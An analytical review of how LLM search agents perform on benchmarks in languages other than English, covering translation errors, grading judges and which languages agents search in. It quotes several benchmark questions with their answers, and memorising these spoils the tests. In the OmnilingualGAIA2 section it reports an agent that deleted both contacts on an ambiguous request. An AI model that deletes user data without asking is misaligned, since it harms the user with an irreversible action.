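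In *When RAG Fails to Equalize*, Havaldar and Santus (2026) asked six models about the headquarters, founding year, industry and leaders of 2,135 companies on 15 stock indices, from the S&P 500 to Ghana's. Without any documents, the models did better on large, English-speaking markets. Supplying the first paragraph of the company's Wikipedia article helped, but the models still tended to score higher on the markets they had done better on without it. On headquarters questions, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 62% for the markets where it had done worst without documents and 98% for those where it had done best, even though the paragraph named the right city. The 62% comes from a small group and could be off by about 18 points. GPT-5's scores ranged from 88% to 99%.

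These models didn't search, so the result concerns reading a short English paragraph about an unfamiliar company. Havaldar and Santus also report that company size doesn't fully explain the gaps, but their control for size is weak. They ranked each company by revenue only against others on the same index, so the largest fifth of Ghana's companies counts as the same size as the largest fifth of the S&P 500. Size could still explain some of the difference between markets.

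Country may also affect which sources an agent uses. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) compared four language models with search engines in nine countries. All four models used a smaller share of domestic news than the average search engine, even for local users searching in their own language, so a mismatch between the user's language and the country's can't explain the result. This difference in news sources doesn't show whether the models' answers were correct.

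### Politicians and national statistics

The US and non-US politicians in Zhu's test differ in country, office and evidence language at once, and the gap in scores between the two groups isn't consistent. Grok-4-Fast's F1 was 5.6 points lower for the non-US politicians (95% interval 1.6 to 9.6), and the smaller of two Qwen models scored 9.9 points lower. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 4.1 points higher on the non-US group when it started from the Wikipedia articles, but 5.3 points lower when it started from only the names.

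Zhu also gave the models passages that Grok-4-Fast had already collected and did not let them search. Grok-4-Fast's gap shrank to one point, and the other models' gaps were no larger than three. This suggests that most of the loss arises while searching. But the result is difficult to interpret, because if Grok-4-Fast's searches had found less about the non-US politicians, the passages should have contained less about them too, and part of the gap should have remained.

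The only one of these studies to vary country and language separately is by Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026), in *NaijaFacts*. They took 100 questions about population and health statistics, such as a country's fertility rate, and asked them about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each question exists in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. Eight models answered from memory. Their average accuracy in two of the languages was:

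| Question language | United States | United Kingdom | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.2% | 49.2% | 20.1% |
| Yoruba | 26.6% | 27.5% | 11.2% |

The models did as well on questions about the United Kingdom as on those about the United States, so "outside the United States" is not a useful category. They scored 30 points lower on the Nigerian questions, even in English. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge matters much more than language, because switching from English to Yoruba lowers scores on the Nigerian questions by only nine points.

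That comparison understates the effect of language. Accuracy on the Nigeria questions started at only 20%, so it could not fall far, whereas the same switch to Yoruba lowers accuracy on the US questions by 24 points. For both countries, Yoruba removes a little under half of the correct answers, so the drop in points depends on how accurate the model was to begin with.

The results may not carry over to search agents. The study varies the language of the question, not of the evidence, and it tests only what the models remember, whereas an agent could look the figures up. A single survey report supplies 81 of the Nigerian answers, so an agent that found it could answer most of the questions.

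## Scores on questions written in languages other than English

Researchers have tested search agents on questions in other languages in two ways. Some have native speakers write new questions about their own part of the web. These questions are worded naturally but have no English equivalents for comparison. Others translate an English test, which allows a comparison but introduces translation errors. Agents usually score lower on both kinds of test than on English ones, but it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from language.

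### Questions about the local web

Zhou, Leon and colleagues (2025) argued in *BrowseComp-ZH* that a Chinese browsing test can't simply be a translation of the English one. Wikipedia and IMDb, which many English searches use, have no close equivalents on the Chinese web, and translated questions often sound unnatural or become easy to solve with a keyword search. Their ten annotators instead chose a fact and then wrote a question in Chinese with that fact as its answer. One question asks for a television drama whose second female lead began acting in 1993, whose first female lead has a husband from Huzhou, and whose male lead appeared on the Spring Festival Gala six years later. The answer is 父母爱情 (*Love of Parents*).

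The annotators tried each question on Baidu, Bing and Google and rewrote it if the answer appeared on the first page of results. They also rewrote questions that both GPT-4o and DeepSeek answered easily with web search. The researchers then dropped 76 questions that another annotator solved within ten minutes and 115 that had more than one valid answer, leaving 289.

In April 2025, OpenAI Deep Research scored highest of more than 20 systems, at 42.9%, and many systems scored below 10%. Turning on web search lowered DeepSeek-R1's score from 23.2%, when it answered from memory, to 7.6%.

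Those scores are now out of date. *SearchArt* (2026) lists 75.3% for GPT-5.4 and 74.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Bathys* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, November 2026) reports that its 27-billion-parameter agent scored 80.5% on the English BrowseComp and 78.2% on the Chinese test, while its smaller agent scored 66.5% and 67.8%. The *Bathys* results don't establish that the gap between English and Chinese has closed, because both agents build on Alibaba's Qwen models, which were probably trained on a lot of Chinese text, and nobody has shown that the two tests are equally hard.

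Scores are lower on the more recent Korean counterpart, *K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), which has 300 questions collected from native speakers, each with at least four steps or conditions. One asks for the fourth track on an album from 2025, given only that the title has five characters and that the lyrics contain 괜찮아 ("it's okay") seven times. GPT-5.5 answered 45.7% of the questions correctly, GLM-5.1 30.7% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 30.0%. The reported scores on the English BrowseComp are 84.4% for GPT-5.5 and 83.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the apparent drops are 39 and 53 points.

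*HyperBrowseComp* (Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues, 2026) contains 423 questions in 13 languages, written by native or highly proficient speakers. About 64% of the questions require something other than plain text, such as a video, a map or a scanned book. One German question starts from a YouTube video about a truck-driving game. The agent has to find the moment when the player criticises how the game shows a pavement, work out which real street this is, and identify a bank nearby. It then has to find which of the bank's continuing businesses had the second-highest operating profit in its 2010 remuneration report. The best system, Gemini 3.7 Flash with its built-in search, answered 31.7% of the questions correctly.

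### Other reasons for a low score

The drop from BrowseComp to *K-BrowseComp* is not a measure of what Korean costs an agent, because much more than the language changed.

One difference is that Lee and colleagues allowed only ten searches per question. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used almost three times as many in the English test by Lu and colleagues, and its BrowseComp score came from its maximum effort setting. On the Korean questions it got wrong, it used an average of 9.8 searches, so the limit may well have kept it from answering some of them correctly. When Lee and colleagues doubled the limit on a sample of 100 questions, Gemma-4-31B's score went from 29% to 28% and the Korean model K-EXAONE's from 12% to 16%. But these are weaker agents, and the result may not hold for one that makes good use of long searches.

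The questions are also very hard for Koreans, though not because of the language. Native speakers with a search engine and 30 minutes per question solved 1 of 30 sampled questions, while GPT-5.5 solved 15 of the same 30. Models from Korean developers had no advantage. The best of them, K-EXAONE, scored 10.3%.

Many of the errors occurred after the agent had found useful Korean pages. For example, one question asks for a K-pop group that meets several conditions, including the members' nationalities and the group's albums. The correct answer is Ladies' Code, but the agent searched for each clue separately, never checked all the conditions against the same group, and answered Winner. An agent could make this mistake in any language. Other failures on the researchers' list do involve language, such as not recognising a rare name under a different spelling, but the paper doesn't estimate how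 much these lowered the score.

How researchers filter the questions also affects scores. Lee and colleagues had Claude write another 100 Korean questions and kept only those that GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash both failed. On a sample of 30 of these, people solved 8 and GPT-5.5 solved 11. GPT-5.5 did worse than it had on the human-written questions and people did better, although both sets were in Korean.

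*HyperBrowseComp* is the clearest example of how comparing scores between languages can mislead. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 60% in Vietnamese, 47% in Filipino and 42% in Uzbek, but only 13% in German. The samples are small, at 19 to 39 questions per language, but the difference between 15 of 25 in Vietnamese and 5 of 38 in German is too large to be chance. The model is unlikely to understand Uzbek better than German, so the German questions are most likely just harder. The question writers met regularly and made their questions more difficult as they learned what the models couldn't do, and nothing kept the difficulty equal across languages. Aji and colleagues warn that difficulty may vary between languages and that the scores don't necessarily show that models are worse in German.

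Scores on two tests in the same language can differ just as much. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered one of the 35 Korean questions in *HyperBrowseComp*, while the older GPT-5.5 correctly answered 137 of the 300 in *K-BrowseComp*. Some of this gap comes from the search tool, since changing the tool also changes the scores, but differences between the questions must account for much of it.

### Can native speakers calibrate the difficulty?

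If native speakers found the German questions harder than the Vietnamese ones, researchers could allow for the difference when comparing scores. Aji and colleagues compared difficulty this way in three languages, using ten questions in each. Participants could search the web but not use a language model, and could give up after an hour.

| Language | People | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
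| Thai | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Vietnamese | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Total | 15 of 30 | 13 of 30 |

The people and the model solved similar numbers of questions, but they had only eight solved questions in common. If their successes were unrelated, they would share about 6.5 by chance, so a question's difficulty for people seems to be a poor guide to its difficulty for the model. This makes it risky to use human scores to correct the model's scores.

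People did twice as well as the model on the Indonesian questions, which may reflect a real language gap. But there were only three of these questions, and the participants differed in skill as well as in language. They spent an average of 90 minutes per question, including those they abandoned.

A better comparison would need an English set with the same rules, filters and search limits, and many more human attempts. *HyperBrowseComp* has no English questions. Until such a set exists, these tests are best for comparing agents in one language and for finding out how those agents fail.

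### The same questions in English and Portuguese

In *MARCA*, Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2026) avoided differences in question difficulty by asking the same 52 questions in English and in Portuguese translation. Each question calls for a list of facts. One requests a report on the film winners at the 82nd Golden Globes, and its checklist has 14 items, such as *The Brutalist* winning best drama. GPT-4.1 marks each item as present or missing, so a report with 12 of the 14 scores 86%. Fourteen models answered every question in each language three times while searching alone and three times while delegating parts of the question to other agents.

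On average, the models scored slightly lower in Portuguese than in English. When they searched by themselves, they averaged 68.9% in English and 67.9% in Portuguese, though eight of the 14 did better in Portuguese. With delegation, the averages were 72.5% and 70.9%. A few models dropped much more. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 70.1% to 59.8% with delegation, and Gemini 3 Flash fell from 82.8% to 73.3% without it. But Gemini 3 Flash lost only one point with delegation, so it does not have a fixed weakness in Portuguese.

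*MARCA* mainly changes the language of the prompt. The Golden Globes winners are easy to find in English, so an agent that receives the question in Portuguese can translate it and search as usual. Almeida and colleagues suspect that some models do this, but note that it would fail for questions about Brazilian government posts or the Copa Libertadores, a South American football competition, if the details are only in Portuguese. The small gap is therefore consistent with the much larger losses that Lu and colleagues measured with translated evidence. *MARCA* also tests only one language other than English, and Portuguese has a lot of text online.

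All the questions in *BrowseComp-ZH* are in Chinese, so it can't show that agents get worse when they move from English to Chinese, although Almeida and colleagues cite it as evidence of this.

### Translated tasks in eleven languages

*MAPS* (Hofman, Brokman and colleagues, 2025) translated four English tests into eleven languages and found a larger gap. The tests contain 805 tasks, but many concern mathematics, programming or security. GAIA, the test closest to web research, has 165 tasks that require an agent to search, browse, read files and calculate. The researchers translated the instructions but left the websites and tools in English because they think most users of other languages work with English resources.

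An agent running on OpenAI's o1 solved 47.4% of the GAIA tasks in English and an average of 35.8% in the other languages tested. Scores on the mathematics and programming tasks barely changed. Those tasks consist mostly of formulas and code, which weren't translated.

Hofman and colleagues then used machine translation to turn the translated GAIA tasks back into English before giving them to the agent, and its score rose to 42%. The remaining 5.4-point gap is more likely to come from information lost in the two translations, wrong or mismatched answer keys, or chance than from a problem with reasoning across languages. The researchers attribute it to deeper limits in such reasoning, but that doesn't follow, because the agent was now reading English.

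Native speakers rated 2,200 of the translated questions and judged 94.2% of them clear enough to answer as confidently as the originals. But a later audit found that some clear questions had the wrong answer attached.

### What repairing the translations changed

In *GAIA-v2-LILT*, Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker (2026) had bilingual linguists go through every task in the *MAPS* version of GAIA in five languages. Software first checked for obvious faults, such as text in the wrong language, and language models flagged possible mismatches between questions and answers. A linguist then corrected each task, and a second linguist and a machine-learning researcher reviewed the result. The share of tasks changed ranged from 81% in German to 100% in Hindi.

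One of the repaired tasks asks for a three-letter country code, and the answer is CUB, the International Olympic Committee's code for Cuba. The machine translator treated the code as an ordinary English noun and replaced it with the Arabic word for a lion cub. If an agent understands the Arabic question, finds the right Olympic records and replies "CUB", the grading software compares the reply with the Arabic word and marks it wrong. This lowers the agent's Arabic score even though its answer is correct.

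Translated benchmarks can also leave English text unchanged when it should be translated. In German chess notation, a rook is a *Turm*, so a German speaker writes the move Rd5 as Td5. If the answer key still has Rd5, an agent that correctly follows German convention is marked wrong. Other translation errors make tasks easier. In one case, the machine translator produced Italian instead of German and included the answer, "Honolulu, Quincy", in the question.

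The repairs raised scores by 10.9 to 32.7 percentage points. The paper writes these gains with percent signs, but they are differences between two scores, not relative increases. The largest gain was for Claude Opus 4.6 in Hindi, which rose from 29.7% to 62.4%, more than doubling its score. The result closest to English was GPT-5.4's in German, at 63.6% against 66.7%, a gap of 3.1 points. The largest remaining gap was 30.3 points, for Claude in Arabic.

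Averaging the five languages gives a clearer idea of how much of the original gap was an error in the test:

| Model | English | Machine translation | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 66.7% | 38.9% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.9% | 41.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.4% | 38.8% | 60.0% |

The repairs removed about 70% of the gap for GPT-5.4, 65% for Gemini and just over half for Claude.

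Broken tasks also make the gap grow as agents improve, because a better agent gains nothing on a task whose answer key is wrong. In English, these three models scored 19 to 32 points higher than o1, but on the machine-translated tasks they scored only a few points above o1's average of 35.8%. This comparison is rough because the sets of languages differ.

The repaired scores aren't a perfect measure either. Besides correcting errors, the linguists adapted some questions. For example, they took a puzzle about returning bottles on an American road trip and set it in Korea, with metric units and a Korean recycling scheme. The new version is more natural for a Korean user, but it is a different task. The reviewers tried to keep the difficulty the same, partly by doing web searches themselves, but didn't use agents to check whether they had succeeded. If some of the new versions are easier, the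 repairs look more effective than they were. The researchers also work for LILT, which sells translation services, and their results suggest that careful human translation is worth paying for.

Kim and colleagues also compared the effects of different corrections. After correction, Gemini's result changed from wrong to right or the reverse in 67.9% of tasks where the linguists had flagged a mismatch between question and answer, and in 40.6% of tasks with awkward wording. These figures are limited evidence about the causes, because many tasks had both problems and some results would change anyway if the agent tried again. Still, the usual fluency ratings seem to be a weak check on a translated test.

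### Separating agent errors from translation errors

Another way to handle translation errors is to leave them in and estimate their effect on scores. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) does this for a test that, despite its name, differs greatly from GAIA. The agent works in a simulated phone with apps such as email and a calendar, and looks things up or makes changes for the user. The researchers translated the requests and the contents of the apps into ten languages, using a shared list of names so that a contact in a request would match the one in the address book. The agent therefore never has to search in one language for evidence in another, or deal with the open web.

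All seven models did worse outside English. A task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. The average gap ranged from 8.8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 18.4 points for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. On tasks that only involve finding information, Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 95.6% to 83.0%.

To explain Claude's gap, the researchers had a language model compare failed attempts with successful English attempts at the same task. It attributed 55% of the gap to the agent, 35% to translation errors and 10% to the grading. Five people reviewed 140 of these verdicts and agreed with 91% of them.

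The share of failures caused by translation depends on which failures are examined. When Claude solved a task in English but failed every attempt in the other language, translation caused 59% of the failures. When it succeeded on some attempts in the other language, translation caused only 12%, since the task was clearly solvable. A study of only the complete failures would have attributed most of the gap to translation.

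In one task, the user asks for events "whose titles begin with 'Research'". The Spanish, Chinese and Japanese versions mistakenly use words for job titles, so Claude looked for people's positions, found none, and failed all three attempts in each language. The Indonesian version has the same mistake, but Claude guessed what the user meant and succeeded every time.

Some cases are harder to classify. In another task, the user asks the agent to delete "my contact from the US", but the address book has two. In English, the singular makes it clear that the user means only one, so the agent asks which. Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian don't have to mark the singular, and in those languages Claude deleted both contacts. The researchers count this as a translation error, but a Chinese user might well write the same sentence. If so, the ambiguity is part of using an agent in Chinese, and a good agent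 should ask before deleting anything.

The agent's 55% share of errors is probably too high. The grading software fails any attempt that makes more changes than expected, even when the agent has only corrected its own mistake and ended with the right result. The researchers count these failures as agent errors, although they acknowledge that many are grading faults.

Across four models in the Qwen3.5 family, the reported gap between scores in English and in other languages grew from 8.1 points in the smallest model to 12.7 in the largest. But English scores also rose. The smallest model scored about 45% lower in the other languages than in English, and the largest about 40% lower, so the gap narrowed slightly in relative terms.

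### When a judge rejects a correct answer

Grading can create a score gap even when the question and answer key are perfect. The simplest method compares characters. *GAIA-v2-LILT* ignores spaces, capitals and punctuation, so "New York" matches "newyork", but it can't match 서울 with "Seoul" unless the key contains both.

A language model judging answers can match different spellings of a well-known name, but it has more trouble with obscure names, which often have several spellings. One question in *K-BrowseComp* involves the baseball pitcher 안우진, whose name could appear in English as An Woo-jin or Ahn Woo-jin. The judge may recognize him from either spelling. If the answer were a little-known engineer, the judge could rely only on the sound of the name and might treat a different spelling as a different person. A list of accepted aliases prevents many of these errors.

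The judge's instructions also affect scores, and they vary between tests. The judge in *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026), a test of factual knowledge in Indian languages, accepts different transliterations but marks an answer wrong if it isn't in the language of the question. The judge in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) receives English aliases and instructions to ignore the language of the answer. An English reply to a Hindi question could therefore be marked wrong in the first study and right in the second. Even with this help, the second judge had a balanced accuracy of 77.4% in a pilot. Balanced accuracy is the average of the rates at which the judge accepts correct answers and rejects wrong ones, and guessing would give 50%.

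Judges can also misread answers or grade them inconsistently. In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, the judge rejected a Spanish answer for misspelling a guest's name as "Dupon", when the agent had correctly written "Dupont". It rejected two Japanese answers for leaving out the currency and accepted a third that did the same.

Grading errors by the judge create a false language gap if they are more common in one language than another. Suppose an agent answers 60% of questions correctly in both English and Hindi, and the judge accepts 98% of the correct English answers but only 85% of the correct Hindi ones. If the judge also rejects every wrong answer, the agent's measured score is 58.8% in English and 51.0% in Hindi.

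The problem seems to be smaller when answers are short and the judge has a list of aliases. Aji and colleagues had three other models regrade 3,384 responses, and overall accuracy changed by at most 0.8 points. But they report this only for all 13 languages combined, so a judge that is too strict in Thai and too lenient in Spanish could still produce a similar total.

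## How agents choose the language and wording of their searches

A search agent can go wrong when it turns the user's question into a query. When the evidence is in another language, the agent has to choose which language to search in and which form of each name to use. An agent looking for the Korean valve maker could search in Korean and still find nothing, because it wrote 정확 where the company's filing has 정밀.

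Agents heavily rewrite users' questions when they search. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, studied logs donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Nearly 80% of the users' prompts had more than 20 terms, while almost all the agents' search queries had fewer than 10 to 15. The median number of queries per prompt ranged from two for Claude to four for Grok.

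Some of the words in later queries came from the results of earlier ones, which is how an agent can pick up a foreign name it didn't know. But ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek often sent several queries at once, and only Claude sent them one at a time. Queries sent together can't use each other's results, so an agent that searches in English and Korean at the same time has to guess a Korean name it might have found by searching in English first.

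Agents also differ in how often they search, and an agent that answers from memory doesn't choose a search language. When Amani and colleagues gave the same 1,000 prompts to several models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran searches for 825 of them and GPT-5.3 for only 140.

### Which languages assistants search in

No academic study seems to have recorded the languages in which commercial assistants run their searches. The only large count comes from Peec AI, which sells analytics of AI search. In February 2026, it published an analysis of over 10 million ChatGPT prompts and 20 million background queries, limited to cases where the user's language matched their country, such as Polish prompts from Poland. For prompts in languages other than English, 43% of the background queries were in English. Nearly 78% of these prompts led to at least one English query, and the share ranged from 66% for Spanish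 to 94% for Turkish.

These figures, at roughly two queries per prompt, suggest that ChatGPT typically ran one search in the user's language and one in English. That makes sense for a question about a product sold worldwide, but the English search is wasted on a question about a Turkish municipal rule. The prompts came from the company's own platform, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Search Often Switches To English In Fan-Out Queries*, so they may not resemble what ordinary users ask.

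The count also leaves out the opposite case, English prompts about companies whose documents are in another language. Nobody seems to have measured how often ChatGPT searches in another language for such prompts.

Academic audits offer only indirect evidence of how agents choose a search language, because they change the language of the user's question and then examine the answer or its sources. *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?* (2026) compared identical health queries in English and in the local language. Using the local language substantially raised the share of local sources in the summaries that search engines generate above their results, to 57.5% in Japan and 36.4% in South Korea. *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (2026) found that the language of the question also affects commercial recommendations, but the interface it tested showed no citations, so the effect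 could come from the search or from the model's own associations.

*Web search in Latin America* found that language models gave local users less domestic news than search engines did. Background searches in English could help explain the difference, but so could a preference for large international sites.

The sources cited in an answer don't reliably show which language the agent searched in. *Sources of Truth* (2026) audited assistants on mental health questions in seven languages. Judged by national web domains alone, only 11.3% of the citations for Spanish questions matched the user's language. Counting Spanish pages on other sites, such as the Spanish section of MedlinePlus, a US government health site, raised the share to 46.2%. ChatGPT cited no sources in 23% of its Japanese answers. It may have searched in English and discarded the results, or it may not have searched.

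### Questions that need more than one language

To observe the choice of language directly, researchers need a test in which they know which languages are useful. Zeng and colleagues published one, *COCOONBENCH*, in November 2026. The name refers to a "language information cocoon", in which an agent keeps searching in languages that lack the evidence it needs. The test's 200 questions come from Wikidata, a database of linked facts.

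Each question gives two or more clues about a hidden target. Each clue fits more than one candidate, but only the target fits them all. The researchers also checked that removing any one clue left more than one possible answer, so in principle an agent has to use every clue.

A fact in Wikidata is the same in every language, but many entities have names in only a few. The researchers used this to work out which languages a question requires. Let R be the set of hidden entities that an agent must find on the way to the answer, and let Λ(v) be the set of languages in which Wikidata has a usable name for entity v. A set of languages L is a *language cover* if it includes at least one language from Λ(v) for every v in R. The size of the smallest cover is

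τ(R) = min { |L| : L ∩ Λ(v) ≠ ∅ for every v in R }

where |L| is the number of languages in L. The researchers kept only questions with τ(R) of at least 2. They also required that the entities counted towards this minimum have no English or Chinese name in the data, so that an agent can't meet the requirement with the two languages it is most likely to use anyway.

One question, slightly simplified, is about a town that has a church named after the Archangel Gabriel. A hieromonk (a monk who is also a priest) was born in a village within the town's territory, and the agent must name the country the town is in. The town is Čelinac, in Bosnia and Herzegovina. Of the two hidden entities, the church has a name in the data only in French (*église Saint-Gabriel de Čelinac*), and the monk, Iguman Antonije, only in Serbian.

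- French alone covers the church but not the monk.
- Serbian alone covers the monk but not the church.
- French and Serbian together cover both, so τ(R) = 2.

A question can have more than one smallest set of languages that is enough to answer it. For a question about identifying a pear, an agent could use Czech with either French or Hungarian. Four fifths of the questions need two languages, most often Lithuanian and Russian, and a few need nine or more.

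The researchers then checked every question for shortcuts by running a fixed set of Google searches in English, in Chinese and in each language of the cover. They searched for the full question and for each clue separately, and removed any question whose answer appeared in the titles, snippets or URLs of the results.

An agent may need to search in one language to learn what to search for in another. For example, one question describes a former judicial official and a veterinarian who had been a mayor, both of whom died in the same Soviet labour camp system, and asks for the present name of the settlement that was its long-term administrative centre. English and Chinese searches returned other camps. A Latvian search for the veterinarian, Teodors Ermansons, gave the name of the camp, Vyatlag, but not the settlement. A Russian search for the history of Vyatlag then gave the answer, Lesnoy.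 Ten models were each given the question in three prompt languages, and only 9 of the 30 runs got the answer right.

However, the cover is a weaker requirement than it looks, because it depends on the names listed in Wikidata, while the agents search the live web. A church in Bosnia and Herzegovina presumably also has a local name, even if Wikidata doesn't list it, and an English page about Čelinac may mention the church. The shortcut check would miss such a page if the answer wasn't visible in the search results, because the researchers didn't open the pages. An agent can also try hundreds of queries outside the fixed set.

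### Where the unsuccessful searches fell short

Each of the ten models received every question in English, in Chinese and in a third language tied to one of the clues, such as French for the Čelinac question. The test used 33 of these third languages in total. The agents could use up to 1,000 turns and six hours per question, so these limits are unlikely to explain most of the failures.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest average accuracy, at 69.7%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the lowest, at 33.8%. No prompt language was best for every model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy was 11.5 points higher with its best prompt language than with its worst.

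Some of the errors behind these scores would occur in any language, because an average question requires the agent to follow about six links between facts. The benchmark has no matching set of questions in which all the hidden entities have English names, so the scores don't measure how much worse agents do because they must search in several languages.

Zeng and colleagues therefore also used software to examine the records of about 2,400 incorrect runs. The software identified the language of each query and counted a language as "entered" if the agent issued a query in it or opened a page whose address showed that language. It then checked, in order, whether the agent had entered every language in a cover, whether its results mentioned the hidden entities, and whether its results included the answer. It labelled each run with the first check the run failed.

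| First step missed | Share of errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed in the prompt language or in English | 5.8% | 439 queries in English about a gallery, when the cover was Persian, Russian, Turkish and Ukrainian |
| Switched to the wrong languages | 22.2% | 15 Russian queries about a river, when the clues needed Hungarian and Slovak |
| Entered some of the needed languages | 37.8% | 36 queries in Ukrainian and none in Dutch |
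| Entered them all but found nothing relevant | 9.6% | German and Serbian searches that never mentioned any entity connected with the clues |
| Found only part of the trail | 19.3% | Found a Ukrainian ornithologist but nothing for the other clue |
| Found all of the trail but not the answer | 3.5% | Found an entity for each clue but no page about the writer they pointed to |
| Answer evidence appeared | 1.9% | Opened the Wikipedia page for the answer but ran out of time |

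The first three rows account for 65.7% of the errors and the next three for 32.3%, allowing for rounding. According to this audit, agents most often fail by switching to languages that don't help or by stopping after the first useful one, and seldom by staying in English.

The agents relied on English more than the 5.8% suggests, because the audit counts a single query as entering a language. An agent that ran 400 searches in English and one in Ukrainian would move from the first row to the third. In unsuccessful runs that entered at least one needed language, 40.9% of later queries were still in English.

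The audit may also miss some switches. It identifies a page's language by its web address. This works well for Wikipedia, where each language has its own subdomain, but not for a French newspaper with an ordinary address. Short queries made up mostly of names are also hard to assign to a language.

Percentages of errors can mislead when comparing models. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate model but had the largest share of language failures, at 80.7% of its errors. The share is high partly because Claude made few errors after it had covered the right languages. The published percentages imply about 30 such errors for Claude and about 150 for Kimi-K3, where they made up about 62% of all errors. Claude had about 130 language failures, fewer than DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 210 or so but more than Kimi-K3's 95 or so.

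### Does missing a language cause the wrong answer?

The audit only records which step an agent missed first, and an agent may miss a step it didn't need. The table therefore doesn't show that incomplete language coverage causes two thirds of the failures.

The successful runs provide a check. Zeng and colleagues applied the same labels to them, and although they don't report how many of the successful runs completed a cover, the number follows from the percentages they do publish:

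| | Runs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Never completed a language cover | about 3,840 | 59% |
| Completed one | about 1,690 | 52% |

About 72% of the correct runs never completed a cover, compared with 65.7% of the incorrect ones. Most runs in the top row succeeded, though almost none would have if the cover were necessary. The agents must have found other ways to the answer, such as English pages that mention an entity Wikidata names only in French, pages whose language the audit didn't register, or an informed guess.

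Runs that completed a cover were less accurate, but this doesn't mean that searching in more languages hurts. An agent that finds the answer quickly stops, while one that is stuck keeps trying and goes through more languages, so harder questions would lead to both more languages and more errors. Runs that completed a cover but then missed part of the evidence failed 54.4% of the time, against 39.2% for all other runs, and for the same reason this difference partly reflects harder questions.

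The third-language prompts come closer to an experiment because the same model answered the same question in each version. The third language is one that has a name for an entity on one of the trails, so it is often part of the cover. For example, asking the Čelinac question in French suggests to the agent one of the two languages it needs.

| Third-language prompt compared with | Completed covers | Accuracy |
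|---|---|---|
| English prompt | +15.3 points (11.0 to 19.7) | +0.7 points (−1.9 to 3.3) |
| Chinese prompt | +18.4 points (14.2 to 22.7) | −1.7 points (−4.3 to 1.0) |

The prompts led many more runs to complete a cover, but accuracy did not clearly change. Accuracy would have risen by about 15 points over the English prompt if every extra cover had turned a wrong answer into a right one. Even at the top of the interval, the gain is about one extra correct answer for every five extra covers.

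This calculation assumes that the prompt affects accuracy only through the cover, which is doubtful. A model may understand a question less well in Lithuanian than in English, which could cancel out any benefit of searching in better languages. The prompt could also lead the agent to search in related but useless languages. Zeng and colleagues argue that it does, because wrong languages caused 34.3% of errors with the third-language prompts and 14.4% with the English ones.

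Much of that last change could come from how the audit labels errors, though. One question about a church needed Dutch and Polish. Given the English prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 searched in Polish but never in Dutch, and the audit recorded an incomplete cover. Given the Polish prompt, it again never searched in Dutch, but also ran dozens of queries in Ukrainian and Russian. The audit labelled this run as having chosen the wrong languages, because Polish no longer counted as progress beyond the prompt. When a question needs two languages and the prompt is already in one of them, an incomplete cover is rarely possible, so the share of such errors was bound to fall.

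The way the agents divided their searches between languages is better evidence that the choice of language matters. The median share of queries in the needed languages was 25.0% in correct runs and 13.7% in incorrect ones, and it was higher in correct runs for all ten models. Among runs that searched in a needed language, the correct ones typically first did so on their fourth search and the incorrect ones on their sixth. After that, correct runs returned to the prompt language for 18.6% of their queries, compared with 36.2% for incorrect runs.

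These comparisons fit the idea that an agent does better when it moves to a useful language early and stays there, but they don't establish it, because the questions differ and an agent may find the right language sooner on an easy question. The researchers also compared different models' runs on the same question in the same prompt language. Among runs that completed a cover, the odds of a correct answer (correct runs divided by incorrect ones) were 1.78 times as high if the agent then found something on the trail, with an interval of 1.09 to 3.05. Among runs already on the trail, the odds were roughly twice as high if the agent found an entity for every clue. Some of these differences could reflect the models' general ability.

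A more direct test would keep the prompt in English and tell some agents to search in the languages that cover the evidence, tell others to search in unrelated languages, and let the rest choose. Any difference in accuracy would come from the search languages. The agent in *Hunt Globally* always runs an English and a Chinese searcher in parallel, but the published results don't isolate the effect of doing so. Searching more without such guidance is not enough, since the agents tested by Lu and colleagues searched more when the evidence was in other languages and still answered fewer questions.

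### Finding the name that the documents use

Searching in the right language is of little use if the agent searches for a name that no document contains. The agent may mistranslate a name, spell it differently from the documents, or literally translate the name of a song, law or institution whose official foreign title is different.

The agent in *MARS* has no retriever to handle differences in spelling. It searches the raw text of Wikipedia in several languages with typed commands that find only exact matches. To search the Chinese edition for a song, it has to supply a string of characters that occurs there.

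To address this problem, the project copies names from the documents for the agent to reuse. When a search returns a passage that introduces an entity, software extracts the title and any other names in the passage and adds them to the result. If a search returns nothing, the software looks for the same words in the English edition and gives the agent the names it finds there.

In one case, a user asks in Chinese who sang "I Just Can't Get Enough". The agent searches the Chinese edition for that title and gets no results, only because the song's actual title has no "I". The English edition contains the longer phrase in an article about the song, "Just Can't Get Enough". The agent searches the Chinese edition again with the shorter title and finds that the band Depeche Mode sang it.

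The project compared this method with two kinds of translation:

| Where the agent got its search names | Searches with no results | Correct entity found | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own translation | 32.2% | 54.1% | 37.1% |
| A translation service | 39.0% | 54.9% | 38.3% |
| Names copied from the documents | 24.3% | 56.7% | 40.3% |

The translation service produced the most empty searches, presumably because a good translation of a name often differs from the name local writers use. Copying names reduced the share of empty searches by about a quarter compared with the agent's own translations.

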